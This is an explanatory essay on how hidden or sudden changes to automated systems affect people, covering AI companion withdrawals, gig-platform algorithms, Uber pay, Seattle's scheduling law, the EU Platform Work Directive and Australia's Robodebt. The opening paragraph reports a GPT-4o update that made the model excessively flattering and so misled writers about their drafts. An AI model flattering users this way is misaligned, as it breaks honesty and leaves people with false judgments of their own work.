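In April 2025, an update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI reversed it within days and acknowledged that changes to the model's default personality could be unsettling or distressing. While the update was live, writers who had learned to take the chatbot's praise as a sign of a good draft could easily have been misled, because their mental model of it, like the caseworker's, was out of date.

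In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some described the old model as a friend or companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Anyone looking for the model could see that it was gone, so the change was not hidden for long. Users mainly lost the authority to choose which model to talk to.

OpenAI later began automatically sending some sensitive conversations, especially those involving emotional distress, to different models. Some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and moved them away from the model they preferred. Users can still select a model, but the company can override their choice in particular cases.

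### How people react when a companion changes

Do and colleagues collected 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. The events involved 19 platforms, most of them designed for companionship.

| What the company changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate shut down completely |
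| Reduced how much people could chat or how long chats were kept | 7 | Chai limited the visible history to 14 days in an experiment |
| Narrowed what people could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | Character.AI's characters became repetitive, according to users |
| Removed one way of reaching the service | 2 | SpicyChat disappeared from Apple's app store |
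| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

In 20 of the 30 cases, the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an old model.

For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities about the platforms, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. Software classified each post by whether its language suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a separate measure scored words associated with grief. The researchers used three other communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant, to help account for unrelated events.

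When an average change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, while the odds rose by 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts. Stress then declined gradually. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%.

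Reactions were stronger when a change took away something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or a kind of conversation. If another kind of change left the odds of suicidal expression unchanged, an otherwise similar change that took away something of this sort would be expected to raise them immediately by about 46%. Practical help also seemed to matter. If a change that came with such help left the odds that a post expressed loneliness unchanged, an otherwise similar change without it would be expected to raise them by about 49%.

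Do and colleagues rightly present these results as changes in what communities express. An upsetting change may attract different people to a forum, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody feels worse. The choice of events probably exaggerates the average effect, because the study included a change only if people lost access altogether or there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The comparisons between kinds of change rest on only 19 events, and companies that offered help may have differed from the others in other ways.

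The study is still useful evidence that a company can take away what people valued in a service while keeping it running. But it mostly concerns loss and distress, and it did not test whether people made worse decisions because a chatbot had changed.

### Why companies change systems quickly

Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 changes, commercial or organisational pressure for 11, and product development for five (one change had two reasons). Delaying a change to give notice would clearly have done harm in some cases. If OpenAI had given a month's notice before reversing the April 2025 update, people would have spent another month with a chatbot that the company knew was too flattering. Detailed warning of a new safety filter could also help people get around it.

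Some companies have little choice about timing. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Janitor AI lost access to a model because of its supplier's terms.

But safety does not always justify a sudden change. Character.AI faced legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November, and it limited those chats to two hours a day until then. Some users still found the loss very distressing. The gradual approach gave them time to prepare, but it also prolonged the risk that the company wanted to remove. A company that has to act at once can at least tell users when it does. Chai's users discovered some new limits only when they reached them, and explanations came later in places such as Reddit comments.

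### Notice, fixed versions and change logs

Advance notice has some experimental support. Do and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, especially if they were strongly attached to it. In the Reddit data, poor communication made no detectable difference to people's immediate reactions, but it was followed by a larger increase in expressions of depression over the next two weeks. The analysis covered so few events that it could easily have missed a benefit. It also did not separate reactions to the announcement from reactions to the change itself.

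To prevent mistakes, a notice has to explain where the system has become less reliable. If the benefits office told its caseworker only that accuracy had risen from 80% to 85%, she might trust the software more, even on the claims it now gets wrong. An instruction to check the income of anyone with two jobs would be far more useful. The supplier could find such problems by running both versions on old claims whose correct awards are known, though this would miss errors in new kinds of claim. People who must react in seconds, as pilots do, also need practice.

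Fixed versions let people keep using the system they know until they choose to switch. Of the three remedies, this protects mental models best, and it returns some authority to users. An office could try a new version on its own cases before adopting it. But an old version keeps its faults, and an airline shouldn't keep the original MCAS just because its pilots are used to it. Companies also have to pay to maintain old versions and will eventually withdraw them. For a chatbot, a fixed model isn't enough if the company can still change the filters or routing around it.

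A change log, a dated record of what a company has altered, takes little work to keep and needn't delay an urgent fix. It cannot prevent the first mistake, because most people will check it only after something odd happens, but it can help them find the cause. Its value depends on what people write in it. The Lion Air aircraft's log listed the warnings from the flight on 28 October, but not the step that had stopped the nose from dropping, which the next crew needed to know.

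## When the rules people work under change without notice

A rule can guide people only if they can find out what it is. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this point with a story about King Rex, who keeps trying to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides each case separately without rules, keeps his rules secret, applies new rules to past conduct, and writes rules that are unclear, contradictory or impossible to obey. He also changes the rules so often that his subjects cannot plan by them, and enforces rules other than the ones he announced.

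Fuller thought these failures were moral as well as practical. *Declaring Law* (2025) calls that claim controversial, and critics such as H. L. A. Hart replied that a wicked government could avoid all eight. But both sides can agree that nobody can plan around a rule they cannot discover, and this applies to companies' rules too. A labour platform, which matches workers with customers through an app or website, sets the pay formula and the ratings, and can change both overnight for everyone.

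### Hidden rules, hidden changes and late notice

Consider again the employee whose monthly rating depends on her employer's formula. Fuller's criteria help to separate three ways in which she might be unable to plan, and a fourth situation in which she can plan but has no say:

| Situation | What the employer does | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | Never explains what the formula counts | Guess, and compare her guesses with her ratings |
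| Hidden change | Stops counting long hours and tells nobody | Keep working late for nothing until she notices |
| Late notice | Announces on 30 June that hours have not counted since 1 June | Adjust in July, but not recover her evenings in June |
| Announced change she cannot refuse | Announces on 1 June that hours will not count from 1 July | Plan for July or look for another job, but not keep the old formula |

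People can learn part of a hidden rule from experience, but what they learn is reliable only until the rule changes. Even notice given before a change can come too late. A parent who learns in the evening that her shift starts at six the next morning may not have enough time to find childcare.

Fuller's list does not include announced changes that nobody can refuse, since people usually cannot refuse a law either. The employee knows the new formula and can act on it, but she has no authority over the rule. Citizens can at least vote against a government, whereas someone who dislikes a company's rules usually has to accept them or leave.

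On 16 October 2024, the social network X, formerly Twitter, announced new terms of service that let it train AI models on what people posted. The terms took effect a month later. In a master's thesis, *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics*, Liu (2026) scored users' posts for anxiety by combining a language model's rating with a list of anxious words. Anxiety about privacy began among artists and other creators and spread to other groups. As it rose, people engaged less on the site and more of them talked about leaving.

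Liu attributes this to the new terms, but the US presidential election was in the same month, and many people left X then because of its owner's part in the campaign. A month's notice gave users time to delete posts or move, but artists whose audience was on X still risked losing it if they left.

### Freelancers judged by a secret formula

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied a hidden rule on a platform where clients hire freelancers. The research took more than three years and combined interviews, documents and Rahman's observations as a registered user.

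Users could easily game the platform's old five-star system, and nearly every freelancer had an almost perfect rating, so clients learned little from the ratings. The platform replaced them with a score and kept the formula secret to make it harder to game. Rahman's own summary, Marxist Sociology's *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), describes how, at the end of a project, some freelancers' scores rose, others did not move, and others fell although nothing had visibly gone wrong. One of the most successful freelancers compared this to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. Those who thought they had worked out the formula struggled to confirm it, because it had changed or seemed to work differently for other people. Freelancers could not appeal their scores or get an explanation.

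Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their reactions varied with how successful they were, how much they depended on the platform and whether their scores had dropped. Dependent freelancers whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to hire them outside the platform, though the platform could suspend them for it. Freelancers who depended on it less looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Rahman calls their situation an "invisible cage", a form of control in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or changes to those criteria.

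The study had no comparison group of freelancers whose scoring formula was published, so it cannot show how much of this reaction came from secrecy. A falling score might drive people away even if they understood it. The study does show why freelancers learned less from experience than they would have from an explanation.

By a rough calculation, a freelancer could need years to learn how one habit affects their score. Suppose that replying to clients within an hour raises the chance that the score goes up after a project from 40% to 60%. That is a large effect, but because luck also matters, the freelancer would need to compare about 95 projects with fast replies and 95 with slow ones to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. At four projects a month, this would take almost four years, and the platform might change the formula in the meantime. A company with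 10,000 freelancers could learn the same thing from one project each.

### Platforms that experiment on workers

Platforms learn about their users by running experiments on them. According to Imperial College London, Uber's engineers said in 2018 that the company was running more than 1,000 experiments at any given time. LinkedIn ran experiments on 20 million people over five years without telling them, and some of the experiments affected people's chances of getting a job.

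Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran (2023), in *The Experimental Hand*, followed one of the world's largest labour platforms for more than a decade and distinguished three periods. At first, the platform explained its tests and let workers decide whether to take part and suggest what to test, and their autonomy grew. In 2014, workers discovered that the platform was testing, without first asking them, new ways of displaying the figures on their profiles. Later it ran many tests at once, on many features and with no clear end.

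Workers had less autonomy once the platform concealed its tests, and they eventually came to see this as a normal part of the job. Tim Weiss, one of the researchers, described the harms in a 2024 *Nature* column, which Law in Action excerpted in *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans*. The platforms tested different ways of scoring work, listing workers' skills and letting them contact clients, and these tests changed workers' ratings and how much work they received. When workers tried to complain or opt out, chatbots blocked their messages. Workers began to see themselves as laboratory rats, and their income and well-being declined.

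The study was qualitative, so it cannot separate the effect of the experiments on income from that of other factors, such as growing competition among freelancers. The workers' apathy could be learned helplessness or a correct judgment that complaining was useless.

Overlapping tests also make hidden rules harder to learn. The freelancer who compares fast and slow replies needs the formula to stay the same for all 190 projects. If the platform moves her into a test of a different formula after the first 50, she may learn little by comparing her later results with her earlier ones, and she won't know that anything has changed.

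### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Workers can partly overcome this disadvantage by pooling their records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 Uber drivers in the UK made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data-protection law to obtain their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

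Uber used to base fares on the time and distance of a trip and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Both depend on where and when the trip takes place, how likely someone is to cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber announced the change but hid much of the new rule. It removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. One driver told researchers that drivers had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

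| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Hourly pay fell much more if waiting time is included, because drivers were waiting longer. In most months since 2023, they have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

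Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable for years, and the mean share per trip supports this. But the company now takes a larger share of expensive fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, yet it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber has to cover its other costs from this money.

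Drivers had also learned which trips paid well and when. In a passage quoted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2021), Fuller argued that a government should respect justified expectations that its past practice has created, even if it never announced a rule. Drivers could make a similar argument about Uber.

Binns and colleagues tested whether this kind of knowledge was still useful by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the model did worse than always guessing the average. The model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but the one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer have helped them.

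Their other results make this less certain. A model trained on trips from 2019 still scored 0.83 for 2024, so some old patterns seem to have survived, and the data from 2022 may have been unusual. A field in Uber's records that normally held the passenger's fare changed meaning in February 2022 and changed back a year later, which may have distorted the model's predictions. The model trained on 2023 also scored 0.89 for 2024. Drivers could therefore learn the new pattern in time if Uber didn't change it again, though each would have far less data than the model.

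The drivers volunteered, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so. They were also a small share of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. Demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, so the study cannot show how much of the fall in pay dynamic pricing caused. Its evidence on how Uber divides fares is stronger, because the new system sets that division directly.

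### What happened when Seattle required notice

A law that requires employers to give notice allows a better test of cause and effect. Many American shops and restaurants use software to match staffing to the number of customers they expect, so workers often learn their hours only a few days ahead and then see them change. Since July 2017, Seattle has required large retail and food-service companies to give hourly workers their schedules two weeks in advance. Employers must pay a worker extra if they change the schedule after that or if the worker gets less than ten hours' rest between shifts. They must also offer additional hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

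Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before the law took effect and again one and two years later. They recruited them through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The comparison group worked for the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. The first survey covered 754 workers in Seattle and 5,394 elsewhere, and the last covered 441 and 2,619. The researchers then calculated

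effect of the law = change in Seattle − change in the other cities.

The share of workers whose shifts changed at the last minute without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect was a 13-point fall.

| Share of workers who reported | Estimated effect of the law, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 |
| Last-minute changes without extra pay | −13 |
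| Good or very good sleep | +11 |
| Being very or pretty happy | +7 |
| At least one hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying bills | −10 |
| Frequent psychological distress | No significant effect |

These improvements are large for a law that many employers did not fully obey. Two years after it took effect, more than 40% of covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice. However, *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2021), an evaluation for the city by the same researchers, explains that the gain in happiness arose largely because happiness declined elsewhere and the law seemed to protect workers in Seattle from a similar decline.

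The method assumes that, without the law, Seattle would have changed as the other cities did. Harknett and colleagues could not compare trends over several earlier years because nobody had collected the data. The US Department of Labor's review of *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (2026) rates the study's causal evidence as low because something else that happened only in Seattle could explain the results. This criticism is reasonable, but it would apply to any study of a law in a single city.

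In *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) used surveys of more than 87,000 workers to study scheduling laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia. On average, the laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 13 percentage points, from 45%. They also reduced the share who had to close a shop or restaurant and open it the next morning. The laws had no detectable effect on cancelled or on-call shifts, and employers did not seem to compensate by cutting wages or benefits. These findings make it more likely that Seattle's law changed schedules, but they do not confirm that it improved sleep or happiness.

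Harknett and colleagues describe an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap that provides some support for the effect on sleep. Researchers randomly chose some stores to receive more stable and predictable schedules, and employees there slept better. The experiment also gave employees more control over their schedules, so it, like the Seattle law, did not isolate the effect of notice.

In Seattle, the extra pay alone could have reduced hardship, and longer breaks between shifts could have improved sleep even if workers had learned of them only the day before. The pay also gave employers a reason to stop changing schedules, and notice is of little use if the schedule then changes. The evidence therefore supports the law as a whole rather than advance notice alone.

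Harknett and colleagues also estimate that the share of workers who sleep well would rise from 31% to 80% if employers eliminated all six kinds of unpredictability measured in the study. This figure deserves little weight because it assumes that benefits would continue at a similar rate under a change about six times as large as the one the law produced. The law reduced the average number of kinds that a worker experienced by only 0.5, from nearly three.

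### Reasons to keep rules secret

The freelancers' platform needed to help clients tell good freelancers from bad ones, because otherwise good freelancers lose work they deserve. Publishing a precise formula can make that harder, because people then aim at whatever the formula counts. Sellers on Amazon, Alibaba and eBay have paid customers for good reviews and used fake accounts to attack their competitors. A tax authority likewise has good reason not to publish exactly which returns it will audit.

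How far the risk of gaming justifies secrecy depends on what people would do if they knew the rule. If clients want fast replies and a score rewards them, a freelancer who replies faster to raise her score cheats no one, and publishing that part of the formula would improve the service. If the score counts reviews, some people will buy them, so the platform has reason to hide how it detects fakes. It could still tell freelancers that reviews, finished projects and response times matter, and roughly how much.

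Preventing gaming is a weaker reason to hide that a rule has changed, or to refuse to review a score that looks wrong. A platform can tell freelancers that response times no longer count without revealing how it catches fraud. Secrecy also had a cost for the platform Rahman studied, which earned nothing when freelancers took their clients elsewhere.

### Reasons to experiment without asking

One argument for experiments is that companies and governments change their policies anyway. If a platform introduces a new scoring system for everyone at once, it may never find out whether the system made things worse. Testing it on some workers first exposes fewer people if it turns out to be harmful. The Gap experiment shows that such tests can also reveal what helps workers. Asking for consent can bias the results, because people who volunteer may differ from everyone else, and people who know which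 version they have may change their behavior.

Public objections to experiments can also be inconsistent. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked people to judge several scenarios. In one, a hospital director tries to reduce infections by putting a safety checklist either on the back of doctors' badges or on a poster. People tended to accept either policy if the director imposed it, but many objected when the director assigned the two at random to see which saved more lives. That preference is hard to defend if nobody knows which policy is better, because imposing one means guessing.

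This is a good reply to anyone who accepts unannounced changes but objects to experiments as such. It is a much weaker defence of the labour platform, because a freelancer may object to both versions of a scoring formula if the platform imposes either without telling her. She also has a reason to dislike a long series of tests in particular, since she can eventually adapt to one bad rule but not to rules that keep changing. In Fuller's terms, a company that keeps running overlapping tests changes its rules too often for anyone to plan by them.

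The purpose of the test matters too. The hospital director wants to prevent infections, and so do patients. A platform may be testing which pay formula brings it the most revenue, and a successful result could leave workers poorer. Workers who get the worse version may lose income while the test runs. The platform could compensate them but has little reason to if they never find out.

Companies can often give notice without ruining an experiment. A platform could announce that it will test two ways of ranking freelancers during March, explain what the test might affect and say when it will end, without revealing who is in which group. This would not be full consent, but a freelancer who stopped getting work in March would know of a possible cause other than her own performance. She could wait until April before drawing conclusions about what clients want. Some people might still behave differently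 because they knew about the test, and the company would have to weigh that against the harm of concealment.

People seem to want platforms to be open about experiments. Replying to Weiss in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40% of users considered transparency the most important feature of a social media experiment, more than chose any other factor, including its purpose or effects. Weiss's proposals include openness about tests, internal ethics boards and industry standards, according to Imperial College London. Straub doubts that an ethical framework will be enough by itself. A company that profits from secret tests has a reason to interpret voluntary standards loosely.

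### Legal duties to give notice

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than voluntary standards. It covers people who work through labour platforms, including the self-employed. Platforms must tell them which kinds of decision an automated system makes or supports, which main factors it considers and how much each one matters. They must do so by the first working day, on request, and before any change that affects working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. Workers' representatives are entitled to more detail, and platforms must consult them about substantial changes to these systems. Workers also have a right to have a person review important decisions.

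Under these duties, the platform whose freelancers Rahman studied would have had to reveal the main factors behind the score and announce changes to how it was calculated before they took effect. A test that altered how the platform scored or allocated work would presumably count as such a change, even if it applied to only some workers, but courts may have to decide how much a platform must reveal about each test.

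The directive does less about late notice, because it requires platforms to inform workers before a change but sets no minimum number of days. A message the previous evening might satisfy the wording. Seattle's law is stricter, requiring two weeks' notice and making employers pay workers extra when they give less. A restaurant that suddenly needs another cook can still change the schedule, and the extra pay compensates the worker for the disruption. A platform could similarly guarantee drivers their old rates for two weeks after announcing new ones, though this would be harder when a formula adjusts rates to demand minute by minute.

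The directive does not let workers refuse a change. Their representatives can object during consultation, but the platform still decides. Drivers who learn exactly how a new formula will lower their pay can use that knowledge to plan, bargain or leave, but they may still earn less.

Notice laws also depend on enforcement. Schneider and colleagues found that the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by anywhere from about 5 percentage points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York City, although the laws were largely similar. New York had won the largest and best-known settlements from employers that broke its law. This is a plausible reason for the difference, though the researchers lack direct evidence for it. Investigators need a company's records to prove a violation, and workers have to know their rights before they can complain.

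EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Because directives bind states rather than private companies, workers in a country that has missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the new duties against a platform in court. The directive does not cover the drivers in the Uber study, since the UK has left the EU. They still have the right to request their own data, which they can use to see how a formula has affected their pay, but not to learn about the next change in advance.

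## How automated government decisions affect the people subject to them

Unlike freelancers who dislike a platform's rules, people who need a government benefit can't look elsewhere, so they depend heavily on contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Australia's Robodebt scheme offered very little contestability. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to claim money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, on a basis that turned out to be unlawful. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

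### What Robodebt automated

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned in it. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became grounds for a debt unless the person could explain it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the commission's overview, describes the main differences:

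| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a mismatch | An officer checked the file and contacted the person | The system sent a letter asking the person to explain the mismatch online |
| Who gathered the evidence | The officer, from the file, the person and the employer | The person |
| Use of averaged income | Rare, and often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the department had accepted no other figures |
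| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | 20,000 letters a week from late 2016 |

The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments. Officers would have needed about 43 years to review them at the old pace, but the department could contact everyone in about 43 weeks by sending 20,000 letters a week.

Once the system had calculated a debt, the department could deduct money from the person's current benefit, take their tax refund or send debt collectors. It could also add a 10% penalty.

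### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt's central calculation divided the income an employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the full financial year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives a benefit for the next 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Her average income is

(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

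To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | While she was working | While she was on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed by the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
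| False overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The software would calculate a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty, even though she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

In the fruit picker example, the imaginary benefits office projected three months of high wages onto the rest of the year. Robodebt started with a correct yearly total but assigned some of it to months without work. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and the commission accepted it as legitimate when other evidence showed a steady income. But people with irregular work are especially likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

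Officials had reason to know this before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. That figure does not show how large the differences were. Government lawyers also warned that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. In Fuller's terms, the government was enforcing a different rule from the one it had announced.

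### How the burden of proof shifted

The department asked people to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help. People could still object to a debt, but many no longer had the evidence they needed.

People who received debt notices also had trouble finding out what to object to, because the notices did not explain the calculation. Some confirmed online that their yearly income figure was right, as it often was, without any warning that the software would then average it. The designers had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Staff had little power to help either. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's claim that officers were not allowed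 to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

The department defended averaging income as a last resort, used only when people had not supplied better information. Governments routinely ask people to prove that they qualify for a benefit, but failure to reply is poor evidence of a debt if the letter may have gone to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could expect most of its reviews to end in averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people subject to the first online version, had debts based on averaging.

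### Distress, refunds and compensation

Some people learned of their supposed debt only when a debt collector contacted them. BBC's *Robodebt* describes people who took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt* quotes a submission in which a single mother wrote that she cried herself to sleep for two weeks because she feared going to jail and did not know where her daughter would live.

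The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been subject to the scheme and had died by suicide, and it linked a third death to one of the department's letters. It was confident there had been others, but accepted that nobody could reliably count them. The testimony shows that the harm went well beyond money. People described feeling like criminals, and some lost faith in government. Because the testimony comes from people who chose to speak, it cannot establish how common severe distress was.

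Some people paid debts they did not owe because they could not face disproving them. That might be learned helplessness in some cases, but someone without the payslips to disprove a debt could also reasonably conclude that objecting was useless.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, the government services minister when the commission reported, counted 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). His figure presumably includes people who received a demand but never paid.

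Compensation took much longer. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and people received about A$112 million in 2022. The lawyers appealed against that settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered claims, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so an equal split would give each about A$3,800. Claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after the first debts.

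### Why successful appeals did not end the scheme

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions, and some won. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal by the department might have produced a more prominent decision, but it did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. As a result, other people with the same problem had no easy way to learn that someone had already won.

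A successful appeal against an automated decision corrects one person's case but can leave the faulty rule in place. If one in 100 people with a wrongly calculated debt appeals, and every appeal succeeds, 99% of the wrong debts remain. Correcting individual cases may be all an appeal body can do if the mistakes come from different caseworkers. But when one formula produces all the mistakes, a single successful appeal provides enough information to correct thousands of cases, as long as someone is required to apply it to them.

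Other checks on the scheme also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017, officials at the Department of Social Services misled the inquiry about their legal advice. Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In the second, the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

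Automation was only partly to blame for Robodebt's false debts. Clerks following the same instructions would have produced the same debts, and people decided to hide the legal problem. But clerks would have worked far more slowly, and some might have noticed a claimant's months without work. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the system was "extremely rigid", because it would apply its rules until someone changed them. Automation made it easy to apply a bad rule on a huge scale, and removed the conversations in which people could have explained why it was wrong.

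### Voice, reasons and consistent treatment

Robodebt was unjust because its results were wrong, but people also care about how officials reach a decision that goes against them. The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the modern study of procedural justice with experiments described in *Procedural Justice* (1975). Some of the procedures they tested let each side present its own case, while others let the decision-maker control the investigation. People tended to consider the first kind fairer, even when they lost.

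Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which is the chance to present evidence and arguments. They thought people valued control over the process mainly because it could influence the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), argued that people also value it because being heard shows that the authority respects them. A 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley supports both explanations. Students who could give their opinion before an experimenter set them a work goal thought the procedure fairest. Those who could give an opinion only after the goal was final still thought the procedure fairer than did those who could not give one at all.

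Research in this tradition also finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they receive reasons and when the authority treats everyone consistently. Automation can make all three better or worse:

| What people value | How automation can remove it | How automation can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | An online form has no place for the fact that matters | Staff spend less time on routine claims and more on disputed ones |
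| Reasons | A notice gives the total without the calculation | The software prints every figure and rule it used |
| Consistency | One formula ignores relevant differences between people | The same facts lead to the same result in every office |

Robodebt's software averaged a seasonal worker's income the same way it averaged a salaried clerk's. This was consistent in one sense, but fair treatment also requires distinguishing between cases that differ in legally relevant ways. The timing of earnings was relevant because the law based the benefit on what each person had earned in each fortnight.

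An agency could also use these findings to look fair without being fair. If people feel better after speaking even when the decision is already final, a complaints line that never changes anything could comfort them, much like the unused button in Glass and Singer's noise experiments. Agencies should therefore measure how many wrong decisions their complaints process corrects as well as how satisfied people are with it.

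### A survey experiment in the UK

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the UK react to the idea of automated government. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample's mix of sexes, ages and political affiliations was similar to the country's. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

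Each participant read three short descriptions: one of tax administration, one of welfare benefits and one of assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. In one version, officials did the work. In another, AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different problem: the government might become dependent on AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody might be able to see how the AI reached them.

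| Version | Perceived loss of control, from 1 to 7 | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI, with benefits only | About 4.50 | 3.71 |
| AI, with benefits and dependency | 5.43 | Lower than with officials |
| AI, with benefits and decisions that are hard to challenge | 5.36 | Lower than with officials |
| AI, with benefits and opacity | 5.43 | Lower than with officials |

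People trusted the government more when they read only about AI's benefits, but they felt they had less control. The researchers had predicted the rise in trust but had made no prediction about control for that description. When a description also mentioned a problem, trust fell and people felt a much greater loss of control. The share of participants who scored above the midpoint of the scale for lost control rose from 45.4% when officials did the work to 81.6% when the description mentioned dependency.

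The experiment measured reactions to descriptions, so it cannot show how people feel after an AI system has decided their tax bill or benefit. The questions about control were also broad, covering whether the country was losing control over important government decisions and whether anonymous forces made decisions that affected the participant's life. Someone could agree with both and still find it easy to correct a mistake in their own tax return.

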